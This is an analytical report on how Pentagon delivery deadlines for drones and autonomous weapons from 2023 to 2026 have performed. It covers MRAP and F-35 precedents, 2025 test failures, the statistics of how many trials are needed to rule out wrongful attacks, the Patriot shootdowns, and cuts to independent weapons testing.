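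Suppose two programs receive the same amount of money. One fields 400 drones after six months, and they hit the right target 30% of the time. The other fields 250 after ten months, and they hit it 70% of the time. The slower program produces about 175 successful attacks and the faster one 120. But a report after six months shows 400 drones from one program and none from the other. If the next year's money depends on that report, the worse program gets it before anyone has compared how often the drones hit the right target.

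The memorandum partly guards against this. Hegseth also wanted measures of each system's use and "mission impact", and he made those the main basis for future funding. He wanted feedback from operators "within days not years", which could quickly expose the 30% hit rate if they were using the drones against realistic jamming. He did not ask for a separate count of errors or accidents, although a careful official could include them under mission impact.

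Programs already keep their official dates unchanged at the expense of accuracy. GAO found that several major programs had delayed important steps without changing the final delivery date, which made it doubt the dates. A better measure would count the time until a unit has a weapon that has met an agreed standard of performance. By that measure, the F-111 took considerably longer than six years.

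### The vehicles that went to Iraq

The best-known success of hurried buying is the mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicle (MRAP), a heavy truck with a V-shaped hull that deflects the blast from a bomb buried in the road. The Humvee, the military's standard light vehicle, has a flat bottom and was vulnerable to such bombs even with extra armor. In February 2005, Marine commanders in Iraq formally requested 1,169 MRAPs. The Marine Corps stopped processing the request that August, apparently because it had decided to buy more Humvees with factory-built armor. Commanders tried again in 2006. Gansler, Lucyshyn and Varettoni (2010) found in *Acquisition of Mine-Resistant, Ambush-Protected (MRAP) Vehicles* that 20 months passed between the first request and an approved requirement.

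After that the program moved quickly. The Marine Corps signed the first contract in November 2006, and vehicles arrived three months later. In May 2007 Robert Gates, then the defense secretary, made MRAPs the Pentagon's top purchasing priority. Sullivan (2009), a GAO director, testified in *Defense Acquisitions* that companies had built ten vehicles by the end of February 2007 and 6,935 by March 2008. Deciding to buy the vehicles had taken far longer than building them, as Greenwalt's theory would predict.

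To meet the deadline, the Pentagon first relaxed its requirements, setting basic standards for crew protection and driving and letting companies propose their own designs. It also accepted higher costs. Flying a vehicle to the war cost about $160,000, eight times as much as sending it by ship, and the military flew roughly half of them. Officials postponed paperwork for so long that they were still completing the formal decision on full-rate production after production had ended.

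The Pentagon also ordered thousands of vehicles before operational testing began and thousands more before it finished. But it rarely skipped a test entirely. Testers started with blast protection and basic driving, and left longer endurance runs and rarer dangers such as lightning for later. Company representatives waited at the test site to report each fault to the factory immediately.

This method produced waste and some dangerous faults. Four of the nine companies that won contracts supplied nothing that troops used in the original program. One of them, Oshkosh, received an order for 100 vehicles because of its reputation. The vehicles failed the tests, and the Pentagon passed them on to the Border Patrol and the FBI. The MRAPs that reached the troops were tall and tended to roll over, and in 2008 three Special Forces soldiers drowned when theirs rolled into a river in Afghanistan. MRAPs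 also performed badly off-road, so the Marines planned to fit about 1,400 of them with better suspension for about $160,000 each, or $224 million in all.

The number of lives the MRAPs saved is uncertain. The Pentagon once estimated as many as 40,000, several times the number of Americans who died in both wars. According to USA Today's *Pentagon lowers the estimate of lives saved by MRAPs*, an official later admitted that this was too high, and the Pentagon gave a new figure of more than 2,000 for Afghanistan alone. Gates replied that nobody could calculate the number, but it was certainly in the thousands.

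The strongest evidence against this is Rohlfs and Sullivan's *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations* (2011), which compared monthly deaths in about a fifth of the Army's battalions in one theater of war as new vehicles arrived. Security rules required it to call the vehicles Types 1, 2 and 3, but a later article by the same two economists, quoted in Breaking Defense (2012), named the armored Humvee and the MRAP. Replacing light vehicles with armored Humvees saved lives in infantry units at a reasonable cost, but replacing armored Humvees with MRAPs, which cost about $600,000 each instead of $170,000, did not appreciably reduce deaths.

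The Pentagon reported a casualty rate of 6% for MRAPs and 22% for armored Humvees. Both findings could be right, because the Pentagon's figures describe the people inside a vehicle, while Rohlfs and Sullivan counted all the deaths in a unit. A unit's losses may not fall if its troops start using more dangerous roads, or if insurgents attack people on foot instead. The MRAPs also arrived as the fighting was dying down, and Rohlfs and Sullivan found some signs that they would have been worth the money earlier in the war. *The MRAP*, a military study, concluded that the casualty data were too unreliable for a firm answer.

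MRAPs probably saved lives, but the evidence is too weak to support two senators' claim in 2007 that the earlier delay had killed between 621 and 742 Americans. The armored Humvee was the purchase with the clearest benefit, and it was also made in a hurry. Production rose from 51 a month in August 2003 to 400 a month about a year later. Greenwalt wants a deadline to force this kind of choice, because the armored Humvee was an improved version of a vehicle that factories were already making.

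### The F-35

The Pentagon tried to save time on the F-35 by overlapping development and production, an approach called concurrency. It signed the main development contract in 2001 and began ordering production aircraft in 2007, only months after the first test flight. Full-rate production did not begin until 2024, according to The Washington Times (2025). By then the manufacturer had delivered nearly 1,000 jets.

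The plan assumed that computer models would reveal most faults before anyone built the aircraft. But tests kept revealing new ones, including cracks in structural parts, and workers had to open up finished jets for repairs. In 2013 the GAO put the expected cost of such refits at about $1.7 billion. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon official then in charge of acquisition, had already called the decision to start production so early "acquisition malpractice".

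The $1.7 billion refit cost was less than 1% of the program's expected purchase cost of roughly $400 billion, so it does not prove by itself that concurrency was a mistake. It might have been worth paying to get good aircraft years earlier, but many of the early jets had software too limited for full combat use, and in 2017 the Air Force considered leaving more than 100 of them without the full upgrade to save money. The Washington Times reports that only 52% of the Air Force's F-35s were fit for a mission in 2023, though shortages of spare parts and repair shops also contributed.

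Greenwalt can fairly object that the F-35 was not a deadline-driven purchase. It is his own leading example of slowness, and it breaks his most important rule. The Pentagon wanted one basic stealth design for three armed services, including a version that could land vertically, and it did not drop those requirements to stay on schedule. The program therefore shows what can happen when an office rushes production without relaxing its requirements.

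### What separates the two

MRAPs used proven technology. South Africa had used vehicles of this kind since the 1970s, and the American military had begun testing them in 2000. By contrast, much of the F-35's software did not exist when the program started. Tate cites a study of space probes that found the same pattern, with nearly all the failures occurring when NASA tried to build a probe faster than its complexity allowed.

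The threat to the MRAPs was also well known. Bombs were killing troops every week, and testers could bury one under a vehicle and see what happened. The F-35's designers, by contrast, had to prepare for air defenses that an enemy might build decades later.

The MRAPs' faults were easier to deal with than the F-35's. Troops drove the vehicles every day, so they found the faults quickly. A mechanic could replace a suspension, troops could learn to avoid soft roadsides, and the military could give a bad model to the Border Patrol. The structure of an F-35 is hard to reach once the jet is finished, and each aircraft is too expensive to give away.

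Money and political support also helped the MRAP program move fast. Michael Sullivan, the GAO director, thought that other programs could copy its proven technology, short list of requirements and competition between companies, but not its emergency war funding or its place as the Pentagon's first priority. *Beware the rush to failure*, a DVIDS article for Pentagon buyers, makes much the same point.

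A lethal autonomous robot resembles both the MRAP and the F-35. A cheap drone's engine, airframe and warhead are mature, so factories can produce them quickly, as they did MRAPs. The software that selects targets is more like the F-35's. Tate argues that engineers can speed up a complex software project only so much, because they have to discover problems as well as solve them. He was writing before AI could do much of the programming, so the limit is probably looser today. But engineers still can't know how the drone will react to real jamming and real fishing boats until it encounters them. Many of the faults they find then would need only a software update.

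A buyer could therefore set different conditions for the two parts. The drones would arrive by a fixed date in a version that attacks only targets an operator has selected. The software that selects targets by itself would have no deadline and would be installed in the same drones only after passing its tests and the senior review. The designers would have to leave room and power for a better computer, which would make each drone somewhat more expensive. If war came before the software was ready, the troops would have useful drones, but the drones couldn't find moving ships after losing their links.

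## What the American drone deadlines of 2023 to 2027 have produced

Since 2023 the Pentagon has set a series of delivery dates for drones, and several have now passed. The first was for Replicator, a program Deputy Secretary Hicks announced on August 28, 2023. She promised "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems (cheap enough to lose in combat) within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest, to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial companies, ran the program.

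### Replicator

According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025), a briefing for Congress, the Pentagon asked to shift $300 million from other purposes in fiscal year 2023, got $200 million from Congress for 2024 and requested $500 million more for 2025. If the full $1 billion bought 3,000 systems, they would cost about $333,000 each on average, including software, which is nearly ten times the price of a LUCAS drone.

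Officials chose the systems in two rounds. They confirmed four by name: the Switchblade 600, Anduril's Altius-600 and Ghost-X, and Performance Drone Works' C-100. They also chose unnamed boats and counter-drone equipment, and reportedly an Anduril underwater vehicle. The Switchblade and the Altius, at least, were existing products. Under Greenwalt's theory, a buyer with only two years should choose such products. Hicks said that the Pentagon would reveal further details "at a time and place and manner of our choosing". The secrecy may have left China uncertain about what the Pentagon was buying, but some members of Congress complained that they also had trouble getting information.

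The military had received only hundreds of systems by the deadline, according to a former official cited by the Congressional Research Service. That official may be T. S. Allen, who ran the first phase at DIU until summer 2025 and said at a public event that his team had supplied "hundreds of drones to warfighters". But DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* attributes similar accounts to several current and former officials. The Pentagon declined to give DefenseScoop a number.

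Allen also said that "thousands more on contract" were still coming off the assembly lines when he left. This is the best defense of the program. Greenwalt had estimated that building a production line alone takes 18 to 24 months, so a factory still working through its orders in August 2025 was not slow. Replicator also went from announcement to deliveries in two years, in a department where the steps before production can take eight. That comparison somewhat overstates the program's speed, because Replicator bought existing products and so avoided most of the development work.

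*Is Replicator Replicable?*, a Harvard Belfer Center study based partly on interviews in Congress, the Pentagon and industry, describes a repeatable buying process as Replicator's second goal. It repeats DIU's statement that, as of August 2025, the unit was on track to deliver the planned number of drones. August 2025 was the deadline, so "on track" can only mean that many of the drones had not arrived. The study left open whether the process could be repeated. By then a DIU official was calling Replicator a "prototype effort" that the armed services would take over, and Hegseth had moved its second phase, on defenses against drones, to a new task force.

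Few of these systems, if any, were lethal autonomous robots. The Ghost-X is a small reconnaissance helicopter, and operators reportedly approve or select the targets of the Altius and the Switchblade 600. "Autonomous" in the program's label seems to have meant mainly that a system could navigate and carry out tasks without constant steering. Seven companies were working on software for autonomy and control, partly so that different drones could cooperate. The Congressional Research Service thought real swarming would probably need further advances in AI or communications. Intentionally or not, Replicator therefore bought airframes first and left the hardest software for later.

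### The test failures of 2025

In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. Some boats rejected their instructions and went into idle, which made them a hazard to other vessels, and crews spent the night towing them to shore. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen stopped.

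The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. But in a routine follow-up report, four sailors complained of repeated security and safety violations and of misleading guidance from Anduril. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software setup. The Wall Street Journal saw the report, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces the newspaper's account.

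On June 23, a boat under tow capsized its towboat and threw the captain into the sea. The Navy stopped the test early and called for help from the Coast Guard and the local harbor patrol, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* attributes the accident to a person who sent "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on".

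Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* reprints a more detailed account of what the software then did. The autonomy mode should have stayed off until the boats were well out to sea, but it had somehow come on. One of its rules was to keep the boat 80 meters away from every other object, which was impossible while the boat was tied to the towboat. The boat sped off, swerved from side to side and capsized the towboat, and the captain had no way of taking control. The two accounts are compatible if the mistaken command also activated the autonomy mode. An 80-meter rule is sensible in open water, and a test is a good place to discover how it affects a boat under tow, but the test should not endanger people on the towboat.

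The boats that collided in July came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the causes of both summer accidents included poor communication between the boats' systems and autonomy software from other companies. DIU then paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. Hammes, who has argued strongly for autonomous weapons, said the Navy was used to taking years over a decision and suddenly had to move fast.

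In November 2025, two Altius drones crashed during Air Force tests in Florida. One fell 8,000 feet after a plane released it, and the other spiraled to the ground in a separate test, according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. On the day of the demonstration, the Pentagon announced another purchase of Altius drones worth up to $50 million.

### When a failed test is a good sign

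Anduril replied that failures are a "natural – and intentional" part of testing and that these were isolated examples among hundreds of tests. In a blog post summarized in Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, it admitted that "we do fail … a lot". The company runs thousands of tests a year. It said that engineers had fixed the fault in the idle boats before testing resumed. In another case, a routine check showed that an Altius launch tube recoiled dangerously. Engineers stopped the demonstration, found a software fault and flew the drone two days later.

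In *Yes Blowing Shit Up Is How We Build*, Hart defends the company by arguing that an explosion on a test range is better than one on the battlefield. Hart has written a book with the technology chief of Palantir, another defense company, but the point is sound, and a company that never had a failure would probably be testing too gently. However, a careless company could give the same defense, so distinguishing careful companies from careless ones requires looking at what happened before and after each failure.

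In the Florida tests, the Air Force wanted to know whether the Altius could take flight after release from a plane and carry out surveillance. This was less ambitious than flying a drone in stronger and stronger jamming until it crashes, which shows a team where the limit is. Anduril already described the Altius as battle-ready and able to launch from the air, so unless the plane or the drone model was new, the Altius failed at something its buyers could reasonably have expected it to do.

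If Anduril's account is accurate, testing worked as it should in the launch-tube episode, because engineers found the danger in a routine check and removed it before the next flight. DIU was also right to pause the software contract. The $50 million purchase looks worse than it was, because officials must have prepared it long before the crash, and some of the money was for testing and training. Still, they evidently did not make the purchase depend on the test results. BlackSea, too, was already building dozens of boats a month while the Navy was finding out whether the software could control them. This overlap of production and testing, known as concurrency, exposes the buyer to the same kind of repair bill as the early F-35s, though a boat is much easier to open up.

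Reuters could not establish how many Altius test flights had failed. Anduril responded that the drone had flown for more than 2,000 hours, but the failure rate can't be calculated without the number of flights and crashes. Two crashes in 400 flights would be a rate of 0.5%, while two in ten would be 20%.

Ukraine provides some evidence for both sides. Anduril sent about 40 Ghost reconnaissance drones there early in the war, and they coped badly with Russian jamming, partly because the company had misjudged how jamming and terrain would affect flight plans. The redesigned Ghost X reached the front in December 2023, and Anduril says it solved those problems. Fielding the drone taught the company something it had not learned at home, but in the meantime Ukrainian soldiers had a drone unsuited to the war.

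### A drone for every squad

Hegseth set the next deadline in July 2025, in a memorandum called *Unleashing US Military Drone Dominance*. He wanted every squad, a unit of roughly nine soldiers, to have small one-way attack drones by September 30, 2026, the end of the fiscal year, and aimed for dominance in small drones by the end of 2027. He also pared back restrictions that had made soldiers reluctant to fly drones, according to Breaking Defense.

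The Pentagon buys drones in bulk through the Drone Dominance Program. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (2025) describes how the Pentagon planned to spend $1 billion over two years in four rounds, called Gauntlets. In each round, military operators fly the competing drones and the best companies receive orders. The first order would be for 30,000 drones at $5,000 each. In the last round, five companies would supply 150,000 at $2,300 each.

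The first trials took place on schedule, between February 18 and March 1, 2026. An official named Metz then told Congress that units would receive all 30,000 drones over the next five months, according to MeriTalk. But by August 25, companies had delivered only 13,440 drones, or 45% of that total, and only three of the 11 winners had completed their orders, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026). The program's tracker listed orders for only 22,320.

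The likely cause was a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts. American law bars the military from using the cheap Chinese components on which Russian and Ukrainian factories rely. Officials knew about the shortage when they set the schedule, and hoped that large orders would lead suppliers to expand. In Greenwalt's theory, a deadline makes the buyer choose what factories can already make, but here the buyer deliberately ordered more than they could make. If this explanation is right, a late first batch is weak evidence about whether the policy works, and the speed of the second batch would be a fairer test.

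"Delivery" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that a company shipped its drones or that the military accepted them. Early in the program, Neros, the fastest company, had shipped all 2,400 of its drones, but the military had accepted only 1,040, according to Breaking Defense's *Under 'Drone Dominance' push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones*. In late August, all the drones from three other companies were still awaiting inspection, which could reflect faulty parts or just paperwork. Officials could appear to be on time by counting shipments, but a unit can't safely use a drone that fails inspection.

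By late September units had accepted 12,080 drones. Halldale's *US Army Drone Supply Outpaces Its Trained Operators* reports that Colonel Gregory Merkl, who directs the Army's part of the program, said this was enough to equip every squad, but that too few soldiers knew how to fly them. Thirteen days before the deadline, Army leaders still described distributing drones to squads as work in progress (Sampson 2026, *As experimental drone battalion ends, Army aims to push drones*). The Army met its goal if owning the drones is enough, but not if each squad must have a drone and somebody who can hit a target with it, and even a squad with one drone and a good pilot can attack only once.

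The training problem was foreseeable. Seck (2025) reported in *No drones for Army squads, teams, 25th Infantry Division leader says* that the Army was learning how few uncrewed systems a unit can handle, and that a division leader did not want drones in squads at all. The Army has since decided to close its Unmanned Assault Battalion, a 600-member unit formed less than a year earlier to apply the lessons of Ukraine. Army leaders say that the battalion was always temporary and that drones belong in every formation.

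Horowitz is less sure of the Army's commitment. In *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, he cites reports that American units fared poorly against Ukrainian drone units in a 2026 exercise in Germany. A mock battle against experienced opponents is a better test of readiness than any count of drones, and the reported result suggests that hardware is no longer the Pentagon's main shortage.

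### What the 2027 targets would deliver

The drones have improved. In the second Gauntlet, in August and September 2026, operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types of drone. All 11 types tested at long range reached 15 kilometers, whereas only 24% of the drones in the first Gauntlet had reached 10, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). This comparison exaggerates the progress, because the second Gauntlet had a separate category for long-range strike, and companies presumably entered drones built for it. Range also doesn't show how many drones would hit a moving vehicle under jamming. Still, range matters in combat, and the Pentagon used the trials to decide which companies to buy from.

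The Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of the second Gauntlet. With the 22,320 from the first, that makes roughly 82,000 toward the program's goal of more than 200,000 by 2027. The third Gauntlet should start about six months after the second, and the fourth about six months after the third ends, so the last trials would fall in the second half of 2027. If companies again need more than five months to fill their orders, many of the last drones will arrive in 2028.

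Most of the drones in the first bulk order are first-person-view drones, so a pilot steers them and picks the target. The Pentagon has often defended its hurry by pointing to autonomous weapons in China and Russia, yet the weapons it has so far bought in the largest numbers mostly don't choose their own targets. Piloted drones have proved their worth in Ukraine, but delivering them well would not show that the same procurement method works for lethal autonomous robots. Later orders may bring more autonomy. Perennial Autonomy, which makes the Hornet and the Bumblebee, came first in the long-range trials.

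Dominance by the end of 2027 is harder to check because it has no obvious unit. A large stockpile would not establish it. Russia and Ukraine build many millions of first-person-view drones a year, according to Inside Unmanned Systems, and even at two million a year, a stockpile of 200,000 would be about five weeks' production. Dan Driscoll, the Army secretary, expected to buy at least a million drones within two to three years, according to TWZ's *Army Sets Out To Buy A Million Drones By 2028*. He also hoped to build a supply chain that could expand quickly in a conflict. Such a supply chain seems more useful than the million drones, because small drones soon become obsolete and a factory can switch to a new design.

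### The budget and the new command

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the office that replaced Replicator, is supposed to grow far faster than any of these programs. Its request for fiscal year 2027 was about 240 times its starting budget. In *The Dawn of the Drone Wars*, Seck (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted $53.6 billion for buying drones and expanding American production, which is apparently the same request, and another $20.6 billion for defenses against drones.

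The whole bulk program, at $1 billion over two years, would use less than 2% of the $53.6 billion, so most of the money would have to go to other things, such as larger aircraft, boats, software and factories. If Congress grants most of the request, the group will have to choose and contract for weapons on a scale far beyond Replicator's. The Army's trouble finding pilots for 12,080 small drones suggests the services may not be ready to receive the weapons.

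In September 2026 Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to speed up the use of autonomous and robotic systems across all the services (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare it. The team's chief executive, Owen West, is on leave as director of DIU, the office that ran Replicator and manages the bulk purchases.

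The team's memorandum of November 30, 2026 set four dates, as Vincent reported:

- By December 4, the team was to send the military guidance on setting up the command and direct the services on career fields in robotics.
- By December 31, it is to confer with Congress about the command's powers.
- By January 7, 2027, the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander.
- By October 1, 2027, the command is to reach initial operational capability.

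The first date has only just passed, so it is too early to judge whether the team is keeping to this schedule. The last date is partly outside the team's control, because a new combatant command needs legislation. The interim steps all concern documents, meetings and a nomination, which is normal for setting up a headquarters, but the Pentagon could open the command on time without improving any weapons. A more informative milestone would be an exercise in which units under the new command fight a competent opponent who jams their drones.

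The table compares the main promises with the results by early December 2026. A target measures performance only if meeting it requires testing what the weapons can do.

| Promise | Date | Result | What the target measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator: thousands of attritable autonomous systems | August 2025 | Hundreds fielded, reportedly thousands more on contract | Deliveries |
| First bulk order: 30,000 small attack drones | About August 2026 | 22,320 ordered, 13,440 delivered by August 25 | Deliveries |
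| Small attack drones for every squad | September 30, 2026 | Enough drones, according to the Army, but too few trained operators | Deliveries |
| Trials by military operators before each bulk order | 2026–2027 | Two of four main rounds held; range improved | Performance |
| More than 200,000 drones in the bulk program | 2027 | About 82,000 ordered or planned | Deliveries |
| Dominance in small drones | End of 2027 | Not yet due; American units reportedly did poorly against Ukrainian ones in 2026 | Performance in principle, but with no clear standard |
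| At least a million drones for the Army | About 2028 | Not yet due | Purchases |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | October 1, 2027 | Not yet due; legislation still needed | Neither (a new organization) |

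## How much testing is enough, and what time pressure does to it

Most of the Pentagon's drone goals since 2023 count deliveries, which don't show how often a weapon will attack the wrong thing. Trials can show that, but ruling out a rare error takes a surprisingly large number of them. That number is easy to calculate, and anyone can use it to check whether a schedule leaves enough time to show that a weapon is safe.

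### What a clean record proves

Let *p* be the share of engagements in which a drone attacks something it should not. If testers run *n* independent trials, the probability that the drone makes no such attack in any of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* were so high that this probability fell below 5%, a clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck, so statisticians treat such values as ruled out. The highest value they cannot rule out is the one that makes (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05. Solving for *p* gives what they call the 95% upper bound:

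*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*

| What the testers want to show | Trials needed | Time at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 wrongful attack in 100, with no failures in the trials | 299 | 30 days |
| Fewer than 1 in 100, with one failure in the trials | 473 | 48 days |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000, with no failures in the trials | 2,995 | 300 days |

Suppose an office has 60 days before its deadline and can run ten trials a day. Even if all 600 trials succeed, the true failure rate could still be nearly 0.5%, which would mean about 25 wrongful attacks in 5,000 engagements. The drone may do much better than this upper limit, but the office cannot honestly promise fewer than 25. To promise no more than five, it would need another 240 days of trials without a failure.

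Insisting on a perfect record can also reject good weapons. A drone that fails once in 1,000 engagements is ten times better than the 1-in-100 standard, yet it has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. If the testers plan 473 trials and allow one failure, the same drone passes 92% of the time, but a hurried office is likely to choose the shorter test.

A deadline does not have to reduce the number of trials, because testers can run them in parallel. With five times as many ranges and crews, the 2,995 trials would fit into the same 60 days. Even if every trial destroyed a $35,000 LUCAS drone, the drones would cost about $105 million, or 0.2% of the $53.6 billion the Pentagon requested for drones and drone factories. Most trials would not destroy the drone, since it can break off just before impact. So an official who is short of time has good reason to pay for more testers.

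The trials also have to include situations in which the drone could make the mistake. If the only vehicle on the range is a target tank, 600 trials without an error don't show whether the drone would attack a bus.

### Why the real number is larger

Real trials are rarely independent. Ten flights on the same day share the weather, light, terrain and target vehicles. In the extreme case, where all ten flights in a day must turn out the same way, 60 days of testing amount to 60 trials instead of 600. The upper bound then rises to 4.9%, or about 240 wrongful attacks in 5,000 engagements. The effective number of trials is usually between 60 and 600. Because they share fewer conditions, ten flights on ten different days provide more evidence than ten flights in one afternoon.

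Conditions on a test range also differ from those in war, and no number of trials in good conditions would reveal how often the drone fails in bad ones. If one engagement in ten takes place in conditions that nobody tested, such as low sun over water with fishing boats nearby, and the drone makes a wrongful attack in a fifth of those, it will make 100 wrongful attacks in 5,000 engagements.

An enemy makes matters worse, because the formula treats failures as accidents that occur at a steady rate. An enemy who discovers that a certain pattern of paint makes the drone ignore a tank, or attack an ambulance, will use that pattern as often as possible. Testers can partly prepare by hiring people to attack the weapon and rewarding them for each weakness they find. The results are hard to include in the formula but may be more useful than another hundred routine flights.

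Drones that recognize targets pose a further problem, because their software follows rules it learned from many labeled pictures, not rules that engineers wrote. It may have learned the wrong thing. If most trucks in those pictures stood on dirt roads, it may partly be recognizing dirt roads, and would then do well on similar pictures but badly in a city. Nobody can find such an error simply by reading the learned rules, so testers have to vary each condition separately. Six types of vehicle, four kinds of light, four kinds of weather and four levels of jamming already make 384 combinations, so 600 trials would cover each less than twice on average.

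A team that updates the software every two weeks and runs ten trials a day gets only 140 trials of each version, and a version that passes all of them could still have a failure rate of 2.1%. Earlier trials still apply if the update changes only the battery display. But retraining the recognition software to spot one new vehicle can change how it classifies other vehicles, and engineers can't always predict which ones.

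### What simulation can replace

A computer can run a million simulated attacks overnight, which makes simulation very useful for finding faults, trying situations too dangerous for a test range, and repeating every earlier test after an update. In a report on faster weapons testing, GAO urged the Pentagon to bring in testers when officials first plan a purchase, test in repeated rounds, and make more use of simulation, including digital twins, which are detailed computer models kept up to date with data from the real weapon. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

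A million clean runs in a simulator establish a low failure rate only inside the simulation. The simulation may leave out salt on the camera lens, and the simulated enemy does only what a programmer imagined. In 2025, a drone boat capsized the boat towing it. A simulator could have revealed that danger only if somebody had thought to simulate a tow.

Live trials show how far to trust the simulator. Before each flight, engineers can record the simulator's prediction, including whether the drone should fail. If it predicts failures well, they can rely on it for similar conditions and save live trials for unfamiliar ones. If the drone fails in ways the simulator did not predict, the million clean runs are weak evidence that it works. The F-35's managers trusted their computer models without this check.

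### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly jets in 2003 show that testing can find a dangerous fault without preventing the accident. Their software tracks flying objects by radar, classifies each one, and either recommends a target to the crew or fires by itself, depending on the mode.

On March 23, 2003, a few days into the Iraq war, a British Tornado jet was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the jet did not reply, probably because of an electrical fault. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

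The British inquiry found that the criteria for classifying an object as an anti-radiation missile were too broad. They covered missiles from all over the world, when they should have been based on those Iraq was likely to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked information that other units had. The crew could have held their fire, and the software would then probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. But they had been trained to react fast and trust the system.

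On April 2, Patriot software reported a ballistic missile where an American F/A-18 was flying. By one detailed account, an officer ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, killing the pilot. In that mode, the crew could stop an attack only if they understood in time what the software was about to do.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software. The system's method for recognizing friendly aircraft had performed poorly, as it had in earlier training exercises. The board wanted operators to have more control. It also pointed out that with about 60 batteries and 41,000 flights, batteries might have tracked friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare fault could kill someone.

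Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. Testers would have needed about 60,000 clean trials to show that the rate was lower, more than any test program could run. Counting clean trials would therefore not have prevented the airmen's deaths. But John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the accidents, found that the Patriot had already misclassified objects in operational tests. Engineers had not adequately fixed the problem, and the crews' training did not include a warning about it. A single strange result may matter more than hundreds of clean ones if somebody has the time and authority to investigate it.

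### The independent test office

In the United States, part of that job belongs to the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The armed services carry out most operational tests themselves, while DOT&E oversees the tests and independently assesses the results. Congress created the office in 1983 after a series of failures, including deadly malfunctions of the M16 rifle in combat, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight.

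In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Navy CRF's *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. He said the office did redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior defense officials agreed that the cuts could speed up fielding but said they put independent oversight at risk. POGO counted 99 programs that the office dropped from its oversight list.

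In *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 30, 2026), GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, as Hegseth intended. But the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

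Oversight is thinnest for the fastest-moving programs. In fiscal year 2024 the office received $10.6 million specifically to oversee more programs in the fast-track middle tier. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the office's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 such programs. The law does not clearly put these programs under the office, and GAO suggested that Congress consider changing that. Congress also ordered a report on how the cuts affected testing, due within 60 days of its 2026 spending law, but the office had not submitted it by May.

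The Pentagon also stopped publishing the office's test reports in August 2026, and said its cuts to the office would save money (Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). A report on how a drone fails under jamming would help an enemy jam it, but the old public reports could leave out such details and still tell Congress and the press that a weapon had done badly.

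The cuts make it harder to find a fault in a weapon before it reaches troops, and harder to learn afterwards whether anyone looked for it. None of this proves that a particular weapon has reached troops with a fault the larger office would have caught.

### One official for speed and for testing

The day before GAO published its audit, Hegseth signed the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). The memorandum put most of the Pentagon's uncrewed weapons under one new manager, including smaller drones, boats, ground robots and the software for autonomy and swarming. The largest existing programs are exempt.

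The manager directs the development, purchase and fielding of these systems. Hegseth wrote that "speed of execution is paramount". The manager also sets the systems' safety standards, oversees their operational tests and decides when they are ready for mass production, and can halt the fielding of any of them where the law allows. The memorandum does not mention the independent test office.

There is a good case for giving one person both jobs. A tester who answers only for safety is not held responsible for delay and can always ask for another month. An official responsible for both safety and speed has to weigh one against the other, and cannot blame somebody else if troops get a bad weapon or get nothing. A manager who controls both the tests and the production line can also report faults faster by going straight to the factory, as happened with the MRAPs. The power to halt fielding is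 also stronger than any power the independent office has, since that office mostly reports on weapons and leaves the decisions to others.

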